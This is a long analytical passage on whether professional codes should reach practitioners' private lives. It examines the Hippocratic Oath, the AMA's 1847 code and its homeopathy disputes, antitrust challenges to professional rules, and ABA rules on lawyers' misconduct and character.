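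Regimen, meaning diet and daily habits, was one of three branches of Greek treatment, alongside drugs and surgery. The doctor promises to use it for the good of the sick, but translators disagree about what he promises next. In Howe's version he will "abstain from whatever is deleterious and mischievous". In Martin's he will safeguard patients from wrongdoing and harm, which could oblige him to act against other people who threaten them. The phrase "first, do no harm" does not appear in the Oath. The nearest Greek phrase, about helping or at least not harming, comes from another medical work of the period, the *Epidemics*.

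The Greek text does not identify who asks for the deadly drug. The doctor could be refusing to help with a patient's suicide, or refusing to take part in a murder for an heir or a ruler. Martin (2020), in the second part of *Healing Heroes*, favors the murder interpretation and cites Xenophon, a doctor from Cos who, according to the historian Tacitus, helped to kill the emperor Claudius with a poisoned feather.

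The next promise mentions only a pessary, a preparation placed in the vagina, although Greek doctors also knew of abortions by food, drink and drugs. Soranus, a physician who wrote around AD 100, quoted it as a ban on every means of abortion. An unsigned 1881 translation, *The Hippocratic Oath*, is equally broad: "neither will I contribute to an abortion". Martin gives reasons to doubt that the clause arose from concern for the fetus. A Greek treatise on women's diseases warned that harsh pessaries could cause sterility and life-threatening inflammation. Husbands also expected to decide whether a pregnancy continued, and Martin finds no evidence that Greeks of the fourth century BC considered the fetus an individual human being. Another treatise in the Hippocratic collection describes a doctor advising a healthy girl on how to end a pregnancy.

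The promise about the stone is the most obscure, though all the following readings have the physician leave the cutting to someone else. Many modern translators take it to rule out all surgery, even for bladder stones. A few think it covers only operations for stones. Steven Miles, an American physician who published a book on the Oath in 2004, suggests that someone may have added the passage in Roman or early Christian times, because Greek doctors around 400 BC were proud of their surgery. Tolsa favours an older proposal that the clause forbids castration, which may have made stones easier to remove.

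Greek doctors worked in their patients' homes. The doctor swears to enter each house for the benefit of the sick and to avoid sexual acts there with women or men, free or enslaved. *Hippocratic Oath*, a translation on a University of Missouri–Kansas City website, has "seduction", which is weaker because a doctor can have sex with a willing partner without seducing them. According to Martin, the law did not forbid a visiting doctor to have consensual relations with a member of the household, so the doctor promised more than the law required. Miles adds that a householder might have been tempted to offer the doctor someone in his household as payment.

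The promise of secrecy covers what the doctor learns during treatment and outside it. In the UMKC translation, "outside" means what he sees or hears "in the lives of my patients", such as a family quarrel he overhears on a visit. Martin translates the same words as "in the course of human life outside treatment", which would also cover gossip from a dinner party. If Martin is right, the doctor promises discretion even about people he never treated, which goes well beyond medical confidentiality.

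### Power, competence and reputation

The Oath can be read as a professional statement because most of its bans forbid a doctor to exploit an opportunity that his work gives him. Doctors know enough about bodies and drugs to heal people or to kill them, as a Commonweal article on the philosopher T. A. Cavanaugh's book about the Oath points out. The Greek word *pharmakon* can mean a remedy or a poison. A doctor who carried such drugs into a stranger's house, and saw and heard what went on there, had opportunities that a neighbour lacked. The Roman writer Pliny accused doctors of poisonings, of fraud over wills and of adultery in the houses of emperors, so the abuses were at least familiar complaints.

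The sexual clause best supports this reading. The doctor promises not to have sex with people in the houses he enters as a doctor, but he doesn't promise to be faithful to his wife or to avoid brothels.

A comparison in Tolsa's article makes that limit look deliberate. In the second or first century BC, a private religious group at Philadelphia, in what is now western Turkey, carved its rules on stone. Its members swore to avoid deceit, harmful drugs, abortion and illicit sex, in the same order as the matching promises in the Oath. But the group forbade a man to have sex with another man's wife, a boy or a virgin anywhere, and told members to expose anyone who did. Tolsa thinks the Oath's ethical clauses may derive from purity rules like these. If so, whoever wrote the clauses narrowed a rule about private life to one about work. Tolsa doesn't draw that conclusion, and an earlier scholar,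 Charles Singer, thought the group had borrowed from the Oath, but the rules differ in scope either way.

The stone clause also seems to concern professional conduct. It divides work between kinds of practitioner, and a doctor who refers a patient to someone better at an operation shows the care that a narrow code requires.

The doctor who swears the Oath asks for honour among all people for all time if he keeps it, and for the opposite if he breaks it. Greeks who swore other oaths often invited ruin if they lied. A speaker in Demosthenes asks to perish utterly, and Herodotus tells of a Spartan whose whole family line died out because he had considered perjury. In a close study of the Oath published in 1996, the classicist Heinrich von Staden concluded that its incentive was "external human approbation and its benefits" and not conscience. A short companion text called the *Law* contains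 the complaint that Greek cities set no penalty for bad doctors except dishonour. This was an exaggeration, since the city of Teos punished the use of harmful drugs with death, but dishonour was probably all that most doctors had to fear.

The Oath's sanction resembles the one that defenders of a narrow code prefer, except that the doctor hopes for honour among "all men", most of whom cannot tell good medicine from bad. Aristotle saw this problem and wrote that a doctor should answer to other doctors. Ustinova thinks Aristotle may have had a real practice in mind, but the Oath does not provide for colleagues to judge one another.

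### Edelstein's Pythagorean sect

Ludwig Edelstein, a German-born historian of medicine, published the best-known challenge to this reading in 1943. He noticed that the Oath rejected helping with abortions, supplying poison to people who wanted to die and performing surgery, although Greek doctors did all three and few Greeks thought them wrong. He then looked for a group that rejected all three and found the Pythagoreans, who lived under strict rules about diet, purity and conduct. They also honoured a teacher as a father, as the Oath does. Edelstein concluded that Pythagoreanism was "the only philosophical dogma that can possibly account for" the Oath's attitude. On his account, the Oath expressed the morality of a small sect and became the ideal of the whole profession only when Christians, who shared its views on abortion and suicide, came to dominate.

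Tolsa reports that scholars have largely dismissed Edelstein's theory that the Oath is a Pythagorean document, for lack of evidence. Edelstein argued by elimination, which works only if no other group could have held the Oath's views. A group at Philadelphia with no known link to medicine also banned poison and abortion. Its rules are probably too late to refute him if the Oath dates from the fourth century BC, but they make his reasoning look less secure. Ustinova defends a weaker version of the theory, in which the Oath shows some Pythagorean influence. She points to the shared secrecy, the elaborate admission of new members and the obligation to share property.

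If Edelstein was right, the promises about the drug and the pessary would still govern what a doctor does to patients, not the doctor's private life. But they would settle a contested moral question in favour of a minority, which is one of the things that makes a code broad. If the pessary clause came from a belief that the embryo has a soul, a doctor without that belief had no professional reason to accept it, whereas any careful doctor could accept a clause based on the fear of inflammation. Whether the clause belongs to a narrow code or a broad one therefore depends on its motive, which nobody recorded.

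Edelstein's wider view of Greek medicine supports the narrow position more than people who cite him tend to notice. In a later essay he held that the early Hippocratic books contain only rules for a doctor's conduct at work, "medical etiquette, one might say", which kept up standards and distinguished experts from charlatans. If he was right about that too, ordinary Greek doctors had something close to a narrow code, and the Oath was the exception.

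### "Pure and holy"

The sentence about life and art is much harder to confine to work, though some translators have softened it. The 1881 version refers to the purity and integrity "both of my conduct and my art", and a reader could take "conduct" to mean conduct towards patients. An unsigned 1884 translation, also called *The Hippocratic Oath*, rules out that reading by having the doctor "live and practice chastely and religiously".

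Von Staden analysed the sentence word by word in 1996 and again in *Character and Competence* (1997). The verb means to watch over something continuously. Von Staden thinks *bios*, the word for life, more likely means a person's manner of living, so far as that depends on deliberate choices, than a livelihood, which would limit the sentence to work. The doctor would then be promising something about his conduct at every hour, much as the GMC once proposed that doctors justify public trust "at all times".

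It is less clear what purity required. In Greek religion, contact with blood, birth or death could make a person impure, and no doctor could avoid all three. Von Staden therefore compares the Oath's sentence with a couplet from the temple of Asclepius at Epidaurus, which told visitors that purity means thinking holy thoughts. The historian Jan Bremmer doubts that the couplet is as old as von Staden supposed. If Bremmer is right, the sentence either is also late or was originally worded differently.

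Von Staden's stronger evidence comes from decrees in which Greek cities thanked their doctors. In the second century BC the people of Aptera in Crete gave the physician Callippus a gold crown and 300 coins, and praised his conduct both in his life and in his art. Another city called the Spartan doctor Damiadas second to none in his art and best in his life. A Latin medical text credits the physician Erasistratus with the stronger view that a good man without learning is better than a perfect expert with a bad character. Scholars doubt that Erasistratus said this, but somebody in antiquity plainly held the broad position. A patient with a dangerous illness would have good reason to prefer the expert.

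The decrees are weaker evidence of professional standards than they seem. Much of their language was formulaic, as von Staden acknowledges. He quotes a decree that praised a tragic actor for the precision of his art and the orderliness of his life, so such praise was not limited to doctors. Other decrees mention only a doctor's work. Above all, grateful citizens wrote the decrees to reward doctors they admired, and giving crowns to doctors of good character did not punish competent doctors who lacked it.

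Ustinova considers the purity clause "much too strict for a mere professional", and Miles finds in the Oath a need for moral coherence between a doctor's personal and professional life. They seem to be right that the Oath covers personal conduct. But the purity clause is nearly useless as a rule because it names no specific act. Two doctors who had sworn it could disagree about whether adultery broke it, and the text would not settle the matter. The clause works better as an aspiration, like the ideals in a modern code that most members never reach. *The Long Fox Lecture* (1904) treated it that way, commending the Oath for cultivating "general as well as professional rectitude".

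### Killing and the purpose of medicine

Other modern readers defend the bans on killing as part of medicine itself. Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, argued that medicine exists to make people healthy and whole, so a doctor who kills a patient on request acts against its purpose. In a separate passage, which appears in Howard Community College's *Greek Medicine*, Kass counts six substantive paragraphs in the Oath, one about teachers and five about patients and their households. Of those five, he assigns three to the ends and means of treatment, two to decorum, and none specifically to private life.

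Cavanaugh (2018), in *Hippocrates' Oath and Asclepius' Snake*, makes a similar argument from history. He thinks the Oath grew out of reflection on the injuries that doctors cause, and that it gave medicine its own ethic of helping the sick and not harming them. In his view, doctors who took part in assisted suicide, euthanasia, abortion or executions would abandon medicine as a purely healing profession. Michael Cook (2025), summarising the book, adds that doctors who take an oath set limits on what they may do, and so refuse to treat medicine as mere technique.

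If this argument works, the promises about the drug and the pessary belong in a narrow code after all, because a doctor who kills is bad at being a doctor. Almost everyone accepts that doctors should help and not harm, but the argument also requires that death always harms a patient who asks for it and, for abortion, a view about the status of the fetus. Doctors can disagree about those premises and still agree completely about what medicine is for. Some legislatures now let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to dying patients, and a doctor who does so may sincerely call it help. Cavanaugh has a good case against the doctor who poisons a patient for an heir, but his case against the doctor who helps a willing patient to die rests on a moral judgment that doctors cannot derive from medical knowledge.

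### The Oath in *Roe v. Wade*

The dispute over the Oath's origin reached the United States Supreme Court in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which found a constitutional right to abortion. Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion surveyed historical attitudes to abortion. The Oath posed a difficulty because American doctors had long revered it and it seemed to forbid the practice. Blackmun followed Edelstein, repeating the claims that most Greek thinkers approved of abortion, at least before viability, that only the Pythagoreans objected as a matter of dogma, and that the Oath became popular when Christian teaching agreed with it. He accepted Edelstein's description of the Oath as "a Pythagorean manifesto" and called this a satisfactory explanation of its apparent rigidity.

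The Court's historical argument relied on one scholar, Edelstein, whose theory has since lost most of its support. The reasoning also had a gap, because even if a Pythagorean sect wrote the Oath, later doctors may have adopted its ban on abortion for their own reasons. Edelstein could still show that the ban did not express a consensus among ancient doctors. This helped the Court because it undercut any claim that medicine had always condemned abortion.

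In *Roe*, the Court derived the right to abortion from a constitutional protection of privacy, not from Greek history. The Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), and the majority dismissed much of Blackmun's historical survey, including his account of the ancient world, as irrelevant. The majority did not need to decide whether Edelstein was right, so the end of *Roe* does not restore the Oath's authority on abortion.

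### What later oaths kept

Modern authors have rewritten the Oath many times. The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted the Declaration of Geneva in 1948, soon after the trial of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg. Like the Oath, it includes promises to be grateful to one's teachers, put the patient's health first and keep secrets. It omits the Oath's gods, its rule about cutting for stone and its rule about sex in patients' houses. It also omits the promise to live a pure life. Doctors dedicate their lives to the service of humanity, but promise "conscience and dignity" only in practising their profession. The declaration keeps the commitment to human life, though by the 2017 revision the association had dropped any mention of when life begins. That revision also added respect for patients' autonomy and a promise by doctors to look after their own health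 so that they can provide good care.

Louis Lasagna, an American physician, wrote another popular version in 1964. In it, the doctor promises to avoid both overtreatment and hopelessness about treatment, and to admit ignorance. Lasagna replaced the ban on killing with a warning. The doctor acknowledges that "it may also be within my power to take a life" and promises to face that responsibility with humility. Lasagna kept the ancient oath's reward almost intact. In the closing lines, which The Evangelization Station reprints, the doctor hopes to be "respected while I live and remembered with affection thereafter".

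Interest in such oaths revived late in the twentieth century. *Swearing to care* (Hurwitz and Richardson, 1997) described a resurgence in Britain, where the British Medical Association had drafted a new Hippocratic Oath. People in computing have also written oaths modelled on the Hippocratic Oath.

Surveys of North American medical schools show that little of the ancient text survived. In a 1989 survey of 126 schools in the United States, only three reported using the original, while 67 used a modified version and 33 used the Declaration of Geneva. Robert Orr and colleagues analysed the oaths that schools in the United States and Canada used in 1993.

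| Content | Share of oaths in 1993 |
|---|---|
| A commitment to patients | 100% |
| Accountability for the doctor's own actions | 43% |
| A ban on euthanasia | 14% |
| An appeal to a god | 11% |
| A ban on abortion | 8% |
| A ban on sexual contact with patients | 3% |

These figures are more than thirty years old, and many schools have rewritten their oaths since. In 2000, 62 of 122 American schools still used some version of the Hippocratic Oath.

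Disagreement among doctors could explain the low shares for euthanasia and abortion, since a divided profession might drop promises that some members cannot make. It does not explain the figure for sexual contact. Hardly any doctor defends sex with patients, and the ban is the most clearly professional rule in the Oath, yet fewer schools kept it than kept the ban on abortion. One likely reason is that regulators and codes now enforce the rule, so graduates do not need to recite it. The wording of a graduation oath is therefore weak evidence of what a profession thinks its members owe. PBS's *The Hippocratic Oath Today* quotes the American Medical Association's 1996 code, which honoured the ancient text as "an expression of ideal conduct", but people can honour an ideal without intending to enforce all of it.

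### How far the professional reading holds

The professional reading fits the promises about treatment, patients' houses and the secrets a doctor learns there, which make up most of what the Oath offers a patient. It fits the promises about the drug and the pessary only under certain assumptions about who asked for the poison and what was wrong with the pessary. The promises to the teacher are professional in a different sense, because they mainly serve existing practitioners. Only the sentence about life and art clearly covers all of a doctor's conduct, and limiting it to working hours strains the Greek.

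Someone who favours a narrow code can accept that sentence in an oath. A Greek doctor chose to swear it, and if he lived badly while treating patients well, he risked his neighbours' esteem but could keep working. A licensing body that put the same words in its code would be claiming the power to end a doctor's career for breaking them, without being able to tell doctors in advance what they forbid.

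## The American Medical Association's 1847 code

The American Medical Association (AMA), a national society of doctors, adopted a code when it organised in 1847. Local societies punished doctors who broke it, whereas the Hippocratic Oath had given Greek doctors no procedure for judging one another. Nearly all of the code concerns professional matters such as visits, fees, secrecy and second opinions. One sentence demands greater "purity of character" from doctors than from any other profession, but the major disputes that followed were about other clauses. The AMA's code mostly stayed out of doctors' private lives, but that did not make the profession neutral.

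### What Percival supplied and what the AMA changed

Most of the code's wording came from England, where Thomas Percival, a Manchester physician, drafted rules for the doctors of the Manchester Infirmary in 1792 and expanded them into *Medical Ethics* (1803). He dealt at length with manners between colleagues. For example, the first doctor to arrive at a joint consultation should wait five minutes for the other, and a doctor who takes over a case should defend his predecessor's treatment as far as honesty allows. Other rules plainly serve patients, such as those on secrecy, sobriety and visiting people who cannot recover. Isaac Hays, introducing the AMA's code, explained that the drafting committee had kept Percival's words wherever they said what it wanted to say.

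The American Medical Association's *Code of Ethics* added duties that patients owed to doctors. A patient's obedience should be "prompt and implicit", and he should never send for a consultant without his own doctor's consent. In a more important change, the committee kept much of Percival's phrasing in a passage on education but nearly reversed its effect.

| Question | Percival, 1803 | AMA, 1847 |
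|---|---|---|
| What does a regular medical education show? | It is the only presumptive evidence of ability, but people can acquire skill without it | It is the only presumptive evidence of ability, and ought to be the only acknowledged right to practise |
| Whom should doctors not shut out? | Anyone who has really acquired the skill | A regular practitioner with a recognised licence and good moral and professional standing where he lives |
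| Whose help may a doctor accept in a consultation? | Any intelligent practitioner's | The same regular practitioner's, but nobody's whose practice rests on an "exclusive dogma" |

Like Percival, the AMA wanted to know whether a practitioner had skill, but it also wanted to know where he had trained, what his local colleagues thought of him and what he believed. Percival himself had apparently stayed away from Oxford and Cambridge because of a test of belief, as he would not subscribe to the Church of England's articles of faith.

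### The consultation clause in use

In a consultation, a second doctor examined the patient and the two agreed on treatment in private. The AMA's clause barred consultation with anyone who practised by an "exclusive dogma" and who rejected what other doctors had learned from experience and from sciences such as anatomy. Its main target was homeopathy, though it names no school of medicine. The German physician Samuel Hahnemann had founded homeopathy on the idea that a substance that causes symptoms in a healthy person will cure similar symptoms in a sick one. The substance was usually given in extremely small doses.

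A test of education would not have excluded many homeopaths. Henry Piffard, a New York doctor who opposed the consultation clause, pointed out in *The Status of the Medical Profession in the State of New York* (1883) that homeopathy had developed within the profession, among members of the county medical societies. He wrote that homeopaths even adopted the AMA's code word for word, apart from that clause. The dispute was therefore about what cures people, since both sides accepted the same rules on secrecy, patents and advertising.

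Supporters of the clause reasonably argued that mixed consultations were pointless. *The New Ethics of the New York State Medical Society* (1882) quotes the example of a patient with violent vomiting and diarrhoea. The regular doctor would inject morphine, the homeopath would give a highly diluted plant remedy, and a botanical healer would want something else, so they could only recite their principles to one another. But if the patient insisted on the homeopath, the regular doctor had to withdraw. *Medical Codes and Oaths* observes that this left the patient entirely in the care of the person the profession considered unqualified.

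The AMA could not stop anyone practising, and most states had repealed their licensing laws by 1847. Local societies imposed the penalties. According to *Progress toward Medical Unity* (1903), the code began as advice and became mandatory only in 1857, through a clause slipped into the AMA's constitution. In 1866 New York's legislature allowed county societies to expel members for irregular practice. The next year the Westchester society expelled a doctor who had bought sugar globules from a homeopathic pharmacy and used them to coax children into taking the medicine he prescribed. Piffard, who was not a neutral witness, thought this was the gravest charge against the doctor. The state society upheld the expulsion. Piffard added that formal trials were uncommon because social and professional pressure drove many doctors out without one. Defenders of a narrow code usually prefer such informal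 pressure to the loss of a licence, but here it punished people whose work nobody had shown to be bad.

Societies enforced the code's ban on advertising too. A Buffalo doctor named Bartlett had announced in local newspapers that he specialised in diseases such as asthma and consumption and treated them partly with medicated inhalation. The Erie County society refused to admit him in 1859, more than two years after the notices stopped. Nobody alleged that the notices were false, and members of the society had taken up the treatment themselves, with good results. The New York Court of Appeals, in *People Ex Rel. Bartlett v. Med. Soc'y of Erie* (1865), ordered the society to admit him because the code bound only those who had agreed to it. Judge Porter admired the code but conceded that, if Bartlett had been a member, his keeping quiet as the code required might have been unfortunate for people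 nearby with those diseases.

The code contained no rule that could be used against a medical society that ignored merit when choosing its members. In 1870 two societies from Washington, DC, sent delegates to the AMA's national meeting. One refused Black members, and the other was integrated because its founders had objected to that refusal. The philosopher Robert Baker recounts in *The American Medical Association and Race* (2014) that a majority of the AMA's ethics committee found no conflict between the segregated society's conduct and the code. A minority replied that the rejected doctors were qualified and had met every condition of membership. The AMA voted 114 to 82 to seat the all-white delegation and turn away the integrated one. Anyone who judges doctors only by professional merit should side with the minority, since colour has nothing to do with skill, care or honesty. Most Southern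 hospitals later required membership of a state society, so exclusion also kept Black doctors from admitting patients. The AMA apologised in 2008.

### New York's break and the 1903 principles

New York's state medical society broke with the national code early in 1882. *The Code of Ethics* (1882) reports that one member, D. B. St. John Roosa, proposed abolishing the detailed rules and punishing only "acts unworthy a physician and a gentleman". That would have replaced a code about professional conduct with a vague standard of character. The society chose a more limited reform and let members consult with any "legally qualified" practitioner, including licensed homeopaths.

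The AMA turned away New York's delegates that summer, a decision that *The American Medical Association and New York’s New Code* (1882) applauded. A year later it required everyone attending its meeting to declare full agreement with the old code. *The American Medical Association* (1883), which did not support New York's reform, protested that this took away members' right to change their minds. New York's society confirmed its new rule by only 105 votes to 99. During the debate, according to *The “New Code” Indorsed* (1883), Roosa said that educated Americans were laughing at a "trade-union code". Some of the losing side left for a rival state association.

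The reformers had financial interests as well. The historian John Haller (2021) notes in *Homeopathy’s ‘Crossovers’ to Allopathic Medicine* that New York specialists earned money from consultations and referrals, and therefore wanted fewer restrictions on them. *The Ethical Schism in New York*, a defence of the new rule, argued that refusing a consultation could be inhuman, and that it would be "suicidal" for business in a small town where the only other doctor was a homeopath.

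Austin Flint, a leading defender of the old code, had a better argument than the one about dogma. He asked how doctors could consult with homeopaths who no longer believed in homeopathy, when they had refused to consult with those who honestly did. By the 1880s many homeopaths used ordinary drugs but kept the name, which still attracted patients. If they were misleading those patients, the profession could punish them for dishonesty under a narrow code, without taking a position on homeopathy itself.

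In 1903 the AMA replaced the code with *Principles of Medical Ethics*. Cathell (1903), in *Was It Wise for the American Medical Association to Change Its Code*, welcomed the removal of the ban on consultations and a preamble that made the principles "suggestive and advisory only". Doctors still could not honourably describe their practice as based on an exclusive dogma or a sectarian system. In effect, a homeopath who stopped calling himself one could join a society that was willing to have him. Haller found that some state and county societies were more welcoming than others, because the AMA let them interpret the principles for themselves. In 1924 the AMA partly revived the old ban with a resolution against voluntary association with "cultists".

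### Patients, incomes or both

Historians have mostly concluded that the code served both patients and doctors' incomes. *Medical Codes and Oaths* describes it as both a statement of ideals and a means of creating a monopoly. Baker gives the drafters more credit. According to Mohr, in *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, Baker reads the consultation clause as an inclusive compromise meant to promote good practice, which the AMA's strongman Nathan Smith Davis and his allies later turned into a dogma for persecuting heretics. The clause gives this reading some support, since it begins by warning doctors not to exclude colleagues "fastidiously". Baker also thinks that the retreat of 1903 left American doctors without ethical guidance for half a century. Mohr objects that Baker shows almost nothing about how the codes affected ordinary doctors' behaviour.

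The rules on fees most openly protected doctors' incomes. Doctors in each town were to agree on general rules for charges and treat following them as a point of honour. A wealthy doctor was not to advise affluent patients for free, because this injured his colleagues. The ban on secret remedies is much easier to defend as a protection for patients. The American Medical Association reasoned that a doctor should share a remedy that worked, and that selling one valued only for its mystery was ignorance or fraud.

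The consultation clause is harder to judge, because it protected patients from a false theory but could also steer them towards harmful treatment. The regular doctors were right to doubt homeopathy, and Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council concluded in 2015 that there was no reliable evidence that it works for any condition. But the regular doctors of 1847 relied heavily on bleeding, purging and blistering. Piffard acknowledged that hospital experience in Paris had shown that patients with certain diseases did better untreated than with the usual methods. A patient who chose a homeopath's sugar pills over bleeding may therefore have done better.

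The boycott may not even have protected incomes. Cathell argued that it let homeopaths pose as victims, and cited figures for 1900 from a homeopathic journal. The United States had 9,369 homeopaths, 88% of the world's total, or about one for every 8,000 inhabitants. Germany, where homeopathy began, had one for every 194,000. But weak American licensing laws for much of the period and the appeal of gentle medicine may also help explain the difference. Haller's study of Rochester, New York, is another reason for caution. He counted only 7 doctors there who had crossed between the two camps in 1913, ten years after the ban ended, and 57 in 1920. He attributes the increase mostly to a critical survey of medical schools published in 1910 and to the First World War.

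### Engineers' bids and doctors' advertisements

In the 1970s the federal government began to challenge professional codes under competition law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to submit competitive bids. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the price, and could approach another engineer only if those talks failed. The society argued that bidding would push engineers to cut corners and lead to unsafe structures.

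In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that price competition might lead to some inferior work, but held that this was no defence. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, does not let a profession argue that competition is itself unreasonable. The society's ban on competitive bidding was also broad, covering both simple and complicated projects and both sophisticated and inexperienced clients.

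The engineers' defence closely resembles Luegenbiehl and Davis's later account of codes, in which a shared rule stops employers from hiring whoever cuts corners. The Court decided that a profession may not use this argument to suppress bargaining over price, even if its members sincerely believe it, but it did not refute the account itself. It also upheld an order barring the society from officially stating that competitive bidding was unethical. Chief Justice Burger agreed that the ban on bidding was illegal but thought the society should remain free to express that opinion. His dissent on this point is relevant to whether a profession can avoid legal trouble by relying on persuasion alone.

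By the 1970s, the AMA's rules forbade doctors to solicit patients, which ruled out most advertising, and restricted the terms on which doctors could work for hospitals and prepaid health plans. The AMA said the rules protected patients from deception and preserved the quality of care. In 1979 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, found that the rules went well beyond preventing deception, because they kept truthful information about prices and services from patients and hindered cheaper ways of providing care. The commission ordered the AMA to stop enforcing them, but let it keep reasonable guidelines against false or deceptive claims and against pressuring vulnerable people in person. An appeals court upheld the order with some changes. In 1982 the Supreme Court divided evenly, which left the order standing but set no national precedent.

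### Whether the fault lay in the test of merit

These cases suggest that limiting a code to professional matters does not make it neutral. Consultations, advertisements and bids are all part of professional work, but the members who defined good practice were competing with the people their rules excluded. They could sincerely mistake a threat to their incomes for a threat to the public.

Defenders of a narrow code reply that the AMA judged practitioners by their doctrines and commercial manners when it should have judged them by what they did to patients. The Westchester doctor's sugar globules harmed nobody, as far as the record shows, and Bartlett's advertisement was apparently true. An engineer who wins a contract with a low bid may design a safe bridge, and a code can punish engineers who design dangerous bridges without forbidding engineers to mention prices.

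This is a good reply where nobody alleged bad work. It is less convincing about the consultation clause in 1847, because a regular doctor could sincerely think that treating a dangerous fever with a minute dose was incompetent. Neither side had reliable figures on how its patients fared, and the regular doctors wrote the rule. A defender of the narrow code therefore needs tests that people outside the profession can apply, such as whether a claim was false or a patient suffered an avoidable injury. It also helps if an outside body can overturn rules that mainly keep out rivals. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, could forbid the AMA to suppress truthful advertising without deciding which doctors were good at medicine.

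## Lawyers' private conduct in American rules and an English judgment

The quarrels over the 1847 medical code were about how doctors worked, whereas lawyers have argued more about whether members should be disciplined for their private conduct. In the United States that argument long centred on moral turpitude, an old legal term for conduct thought base or depraved, which was once a common ground for disbarring lawyers. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national society, publishes model rules that become binding only when a state adopts them, usually through its supreme court. A lawyer who breaks the adopted rules can lose the right to practise.

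### From moral turpitude to fitness

In 1969 the ABA adopted a Model Code that separated aspirations from enforceable rules, as the law professor Jon Lee recounts in *Catching Unfitness* (2021). One aspiration was to refrain from "morally reprehensible conduct". The enforceable rule forbade dishonesty, illegal conduct involving moral turpitude, conduct prejudicial to the administration of justice, and any other conduct that reflected badly on a lawyer's fitness to practise. The scope of that last clause was unclear, and in 1970 Donald Weckstein, a scholar of legal ethics, wondered whether it might include "growing a beard" or co-owning a nightclub with a football player.

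A court applying the moral turpitude clause had to decide how wicked an offence was. That decision depended on what the judges thought wicked, and they could make it without considering whether the offender was any worse as a lawyer.

The ABA began replacing the code in 1977. A 1980 draft would have covered any crime "or other deliberately wrongful act" that reflected badly on a lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness, which could have included lawful private wrongs. By 1982 the drafters had narrowed this to criminal or fraudulent acts. In February 1983 the ABA accepted an amendment from Iowa's bar association that left only criminal acts and put dishonesty in a separate clause. The resulting Model Rule 8.4(b) makes it misconduct to commit a criminal act that reflects adversely on a lawyer's "honesty, trustworthiness or fitness as a lawyer in other respects".

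The ABA's official comment on the rule criticises the old label, "moral turpitude", because it could cover matters of personal morality, such as adultery, that have "no specific connection to fitness for the practice of law". Lawyers remain answerable to the criminal courts for every offence, but they answer to the profession only for offences that show they lack some characteristic relevant to legal work, which is very nearly the principle of a narrow code.

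### Which offences count

Rule 8.4(b) requires that the lawyer has committed a crime and that the crime reflects on their fitness as a lawyer. Adultery fails the second condition even in a state that still makes it a crime. Fraud and wilfully failing to file a tax return meet it, and the rule's comment adds offences involving violence, breach of trust or serious interference with the administration of justice. Repeated minor offences can also count, because the pattern may show indifference to legal obligations.

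Violence is the hardest of these to justify. A lawyer who starts fights in bars may draft excellent wills, and the comment does not explain how violence affects legal work. Perhaps a violent lawyer is dangerous to frightened clients and angry opponents, which would be a professional reason. Or perhaps anyone who injures people shows contempt for the law, but that is true of most serious crimes and comes close to bringing back moral turpitude under another name. A recent Florida case could be argued either way. *Although she has repeat assault arrests, lawyer is not 'beyond redemption'* (Ward, 2026) reports that the state's supreme court disbarred a lawyer whom police had arrested twice in seven years, for alleged crimes including aggravated battery with a deadly weapon and accelerating a vehicle towards a pedestrian. Most people would not hire her, some out of fear and others out of moral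 disapproval, but only the fear concerns the service she provides.

Rule 8.4(c), which covers dishonesty, requires neither a crime nor a link to practice. Read literally, it applies to a lawyer who lies to a spouse about an affair, so the exemption for adultery might give little protection. The setting of the lie seems to matter, however, because a lawyer who misleads a court has failed at legal work, whatever the lie is about. Lee mentions Bill Clinton among the lawyers whom disciplinary authorities have sanctioned, and they punished him for misleading testimony in a lawsuit, not for the affair he was testifying about.

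The term "moral turpitude" also remains in use after the code that contained it was replaced. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 8.4*, which governs lawyers in Washington, has the same comment about adultery, but a separate D.C. statute requires disbarment for any crime involving moral turpitude.

### Good character at admission

American states apply a broader test to applicants than to lawyers already in practice. Applicants must show good moral character, and a committee may ask about debts, arrests or conduct at university that would never lead to proceedings against a practising lawyer.

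Deborah Rhode, a law professor at Stanford, made the best-known criticism of this requirement in a 1985 article, *Moral Character as a Professional Credential*. She argued that committees applied a vague standard inconsistently, and that the profession was stricter with applicants than with its own members. She also thought the inquiry came too early, because most applicants have not yet faced the temptations of practice, such as control of a client's money when the firm is short of cash, and people's honesty depends a good deal on their circumstances. If she was right, a committee can learn little from a youthful offence about how someone will treat clients. Researchers have since tested this claim against disciplinary records.

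Admissions committees have some reason to ask more about the private conduct of applicants than about that of practising lawyers. Applicants have no record as lawyers, so a committee needs other evidence of how they will behave. Refusing someone entry also takes away less than ending a career, although law graduates have usually spent three years and a great deal of money on qualifying. These points justify treating private conduct as evidence about future work, but not rejecting applicants because the committee disapproves of how they live.

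Character inquiries have also considered applicants' political opinions. Gilles (2026), in *Rethinking Pennsylvania Rule of Professional Responsibility 8.4(g)*, describes the case of Raphael Konigsberg, whom California refused to admit to the bar in the 1950s. He would not say whether he had been a Communist, and he had criticised the Korean War in a local newspaper. In 1957 the United States Supreme Court kept the character requirement but held that neither fact was a rational ground for finding his character bad. Four years later the Court let California keep him out because he still refused to answer the committee's questions.

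### The 2016 rule on harassment and discrimination

After narrowing its rule on private crimes, the ABA widened its rules on how lawyers treat other people. Model Rule 8.4(g), adopted in 2016, forbids "conduct that the lawyer knows or reasonably should know is harassment or discrimination" on any of eleven grounds, including race, sex, religion, disability, gender identity and socioeconomic status. The rule applies to conduct "related to the practice of law", which includes dealing with clients, witnesses and colleagues, running a firm, and taking part in bar association, business or social events connected with practice. Lawyers may still turn down clients as other rules allow, and may give "legitimate advice or advocacy".

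The ABA had dealt with the subject in a comment since 1998. *ABA Model Rule 8.4(g)* (2023), an outline by the Christian Legal Society, which opposes the new rule, compares the rule with that comment.

| | Comment of 1998 | Rule 8.4(g) of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | The lawyer acts knowingly | The lawyer knows or reasonably should know |
| Setting | Representing a client | Anything related to practice, including some social events |
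| Conduct | Words or conduct showing bias or prejudice | Harassment or discrimination, including derogatory or demeaning words |
| Harm | Prejudice to the administration of justice | None that a regulator has to prove |

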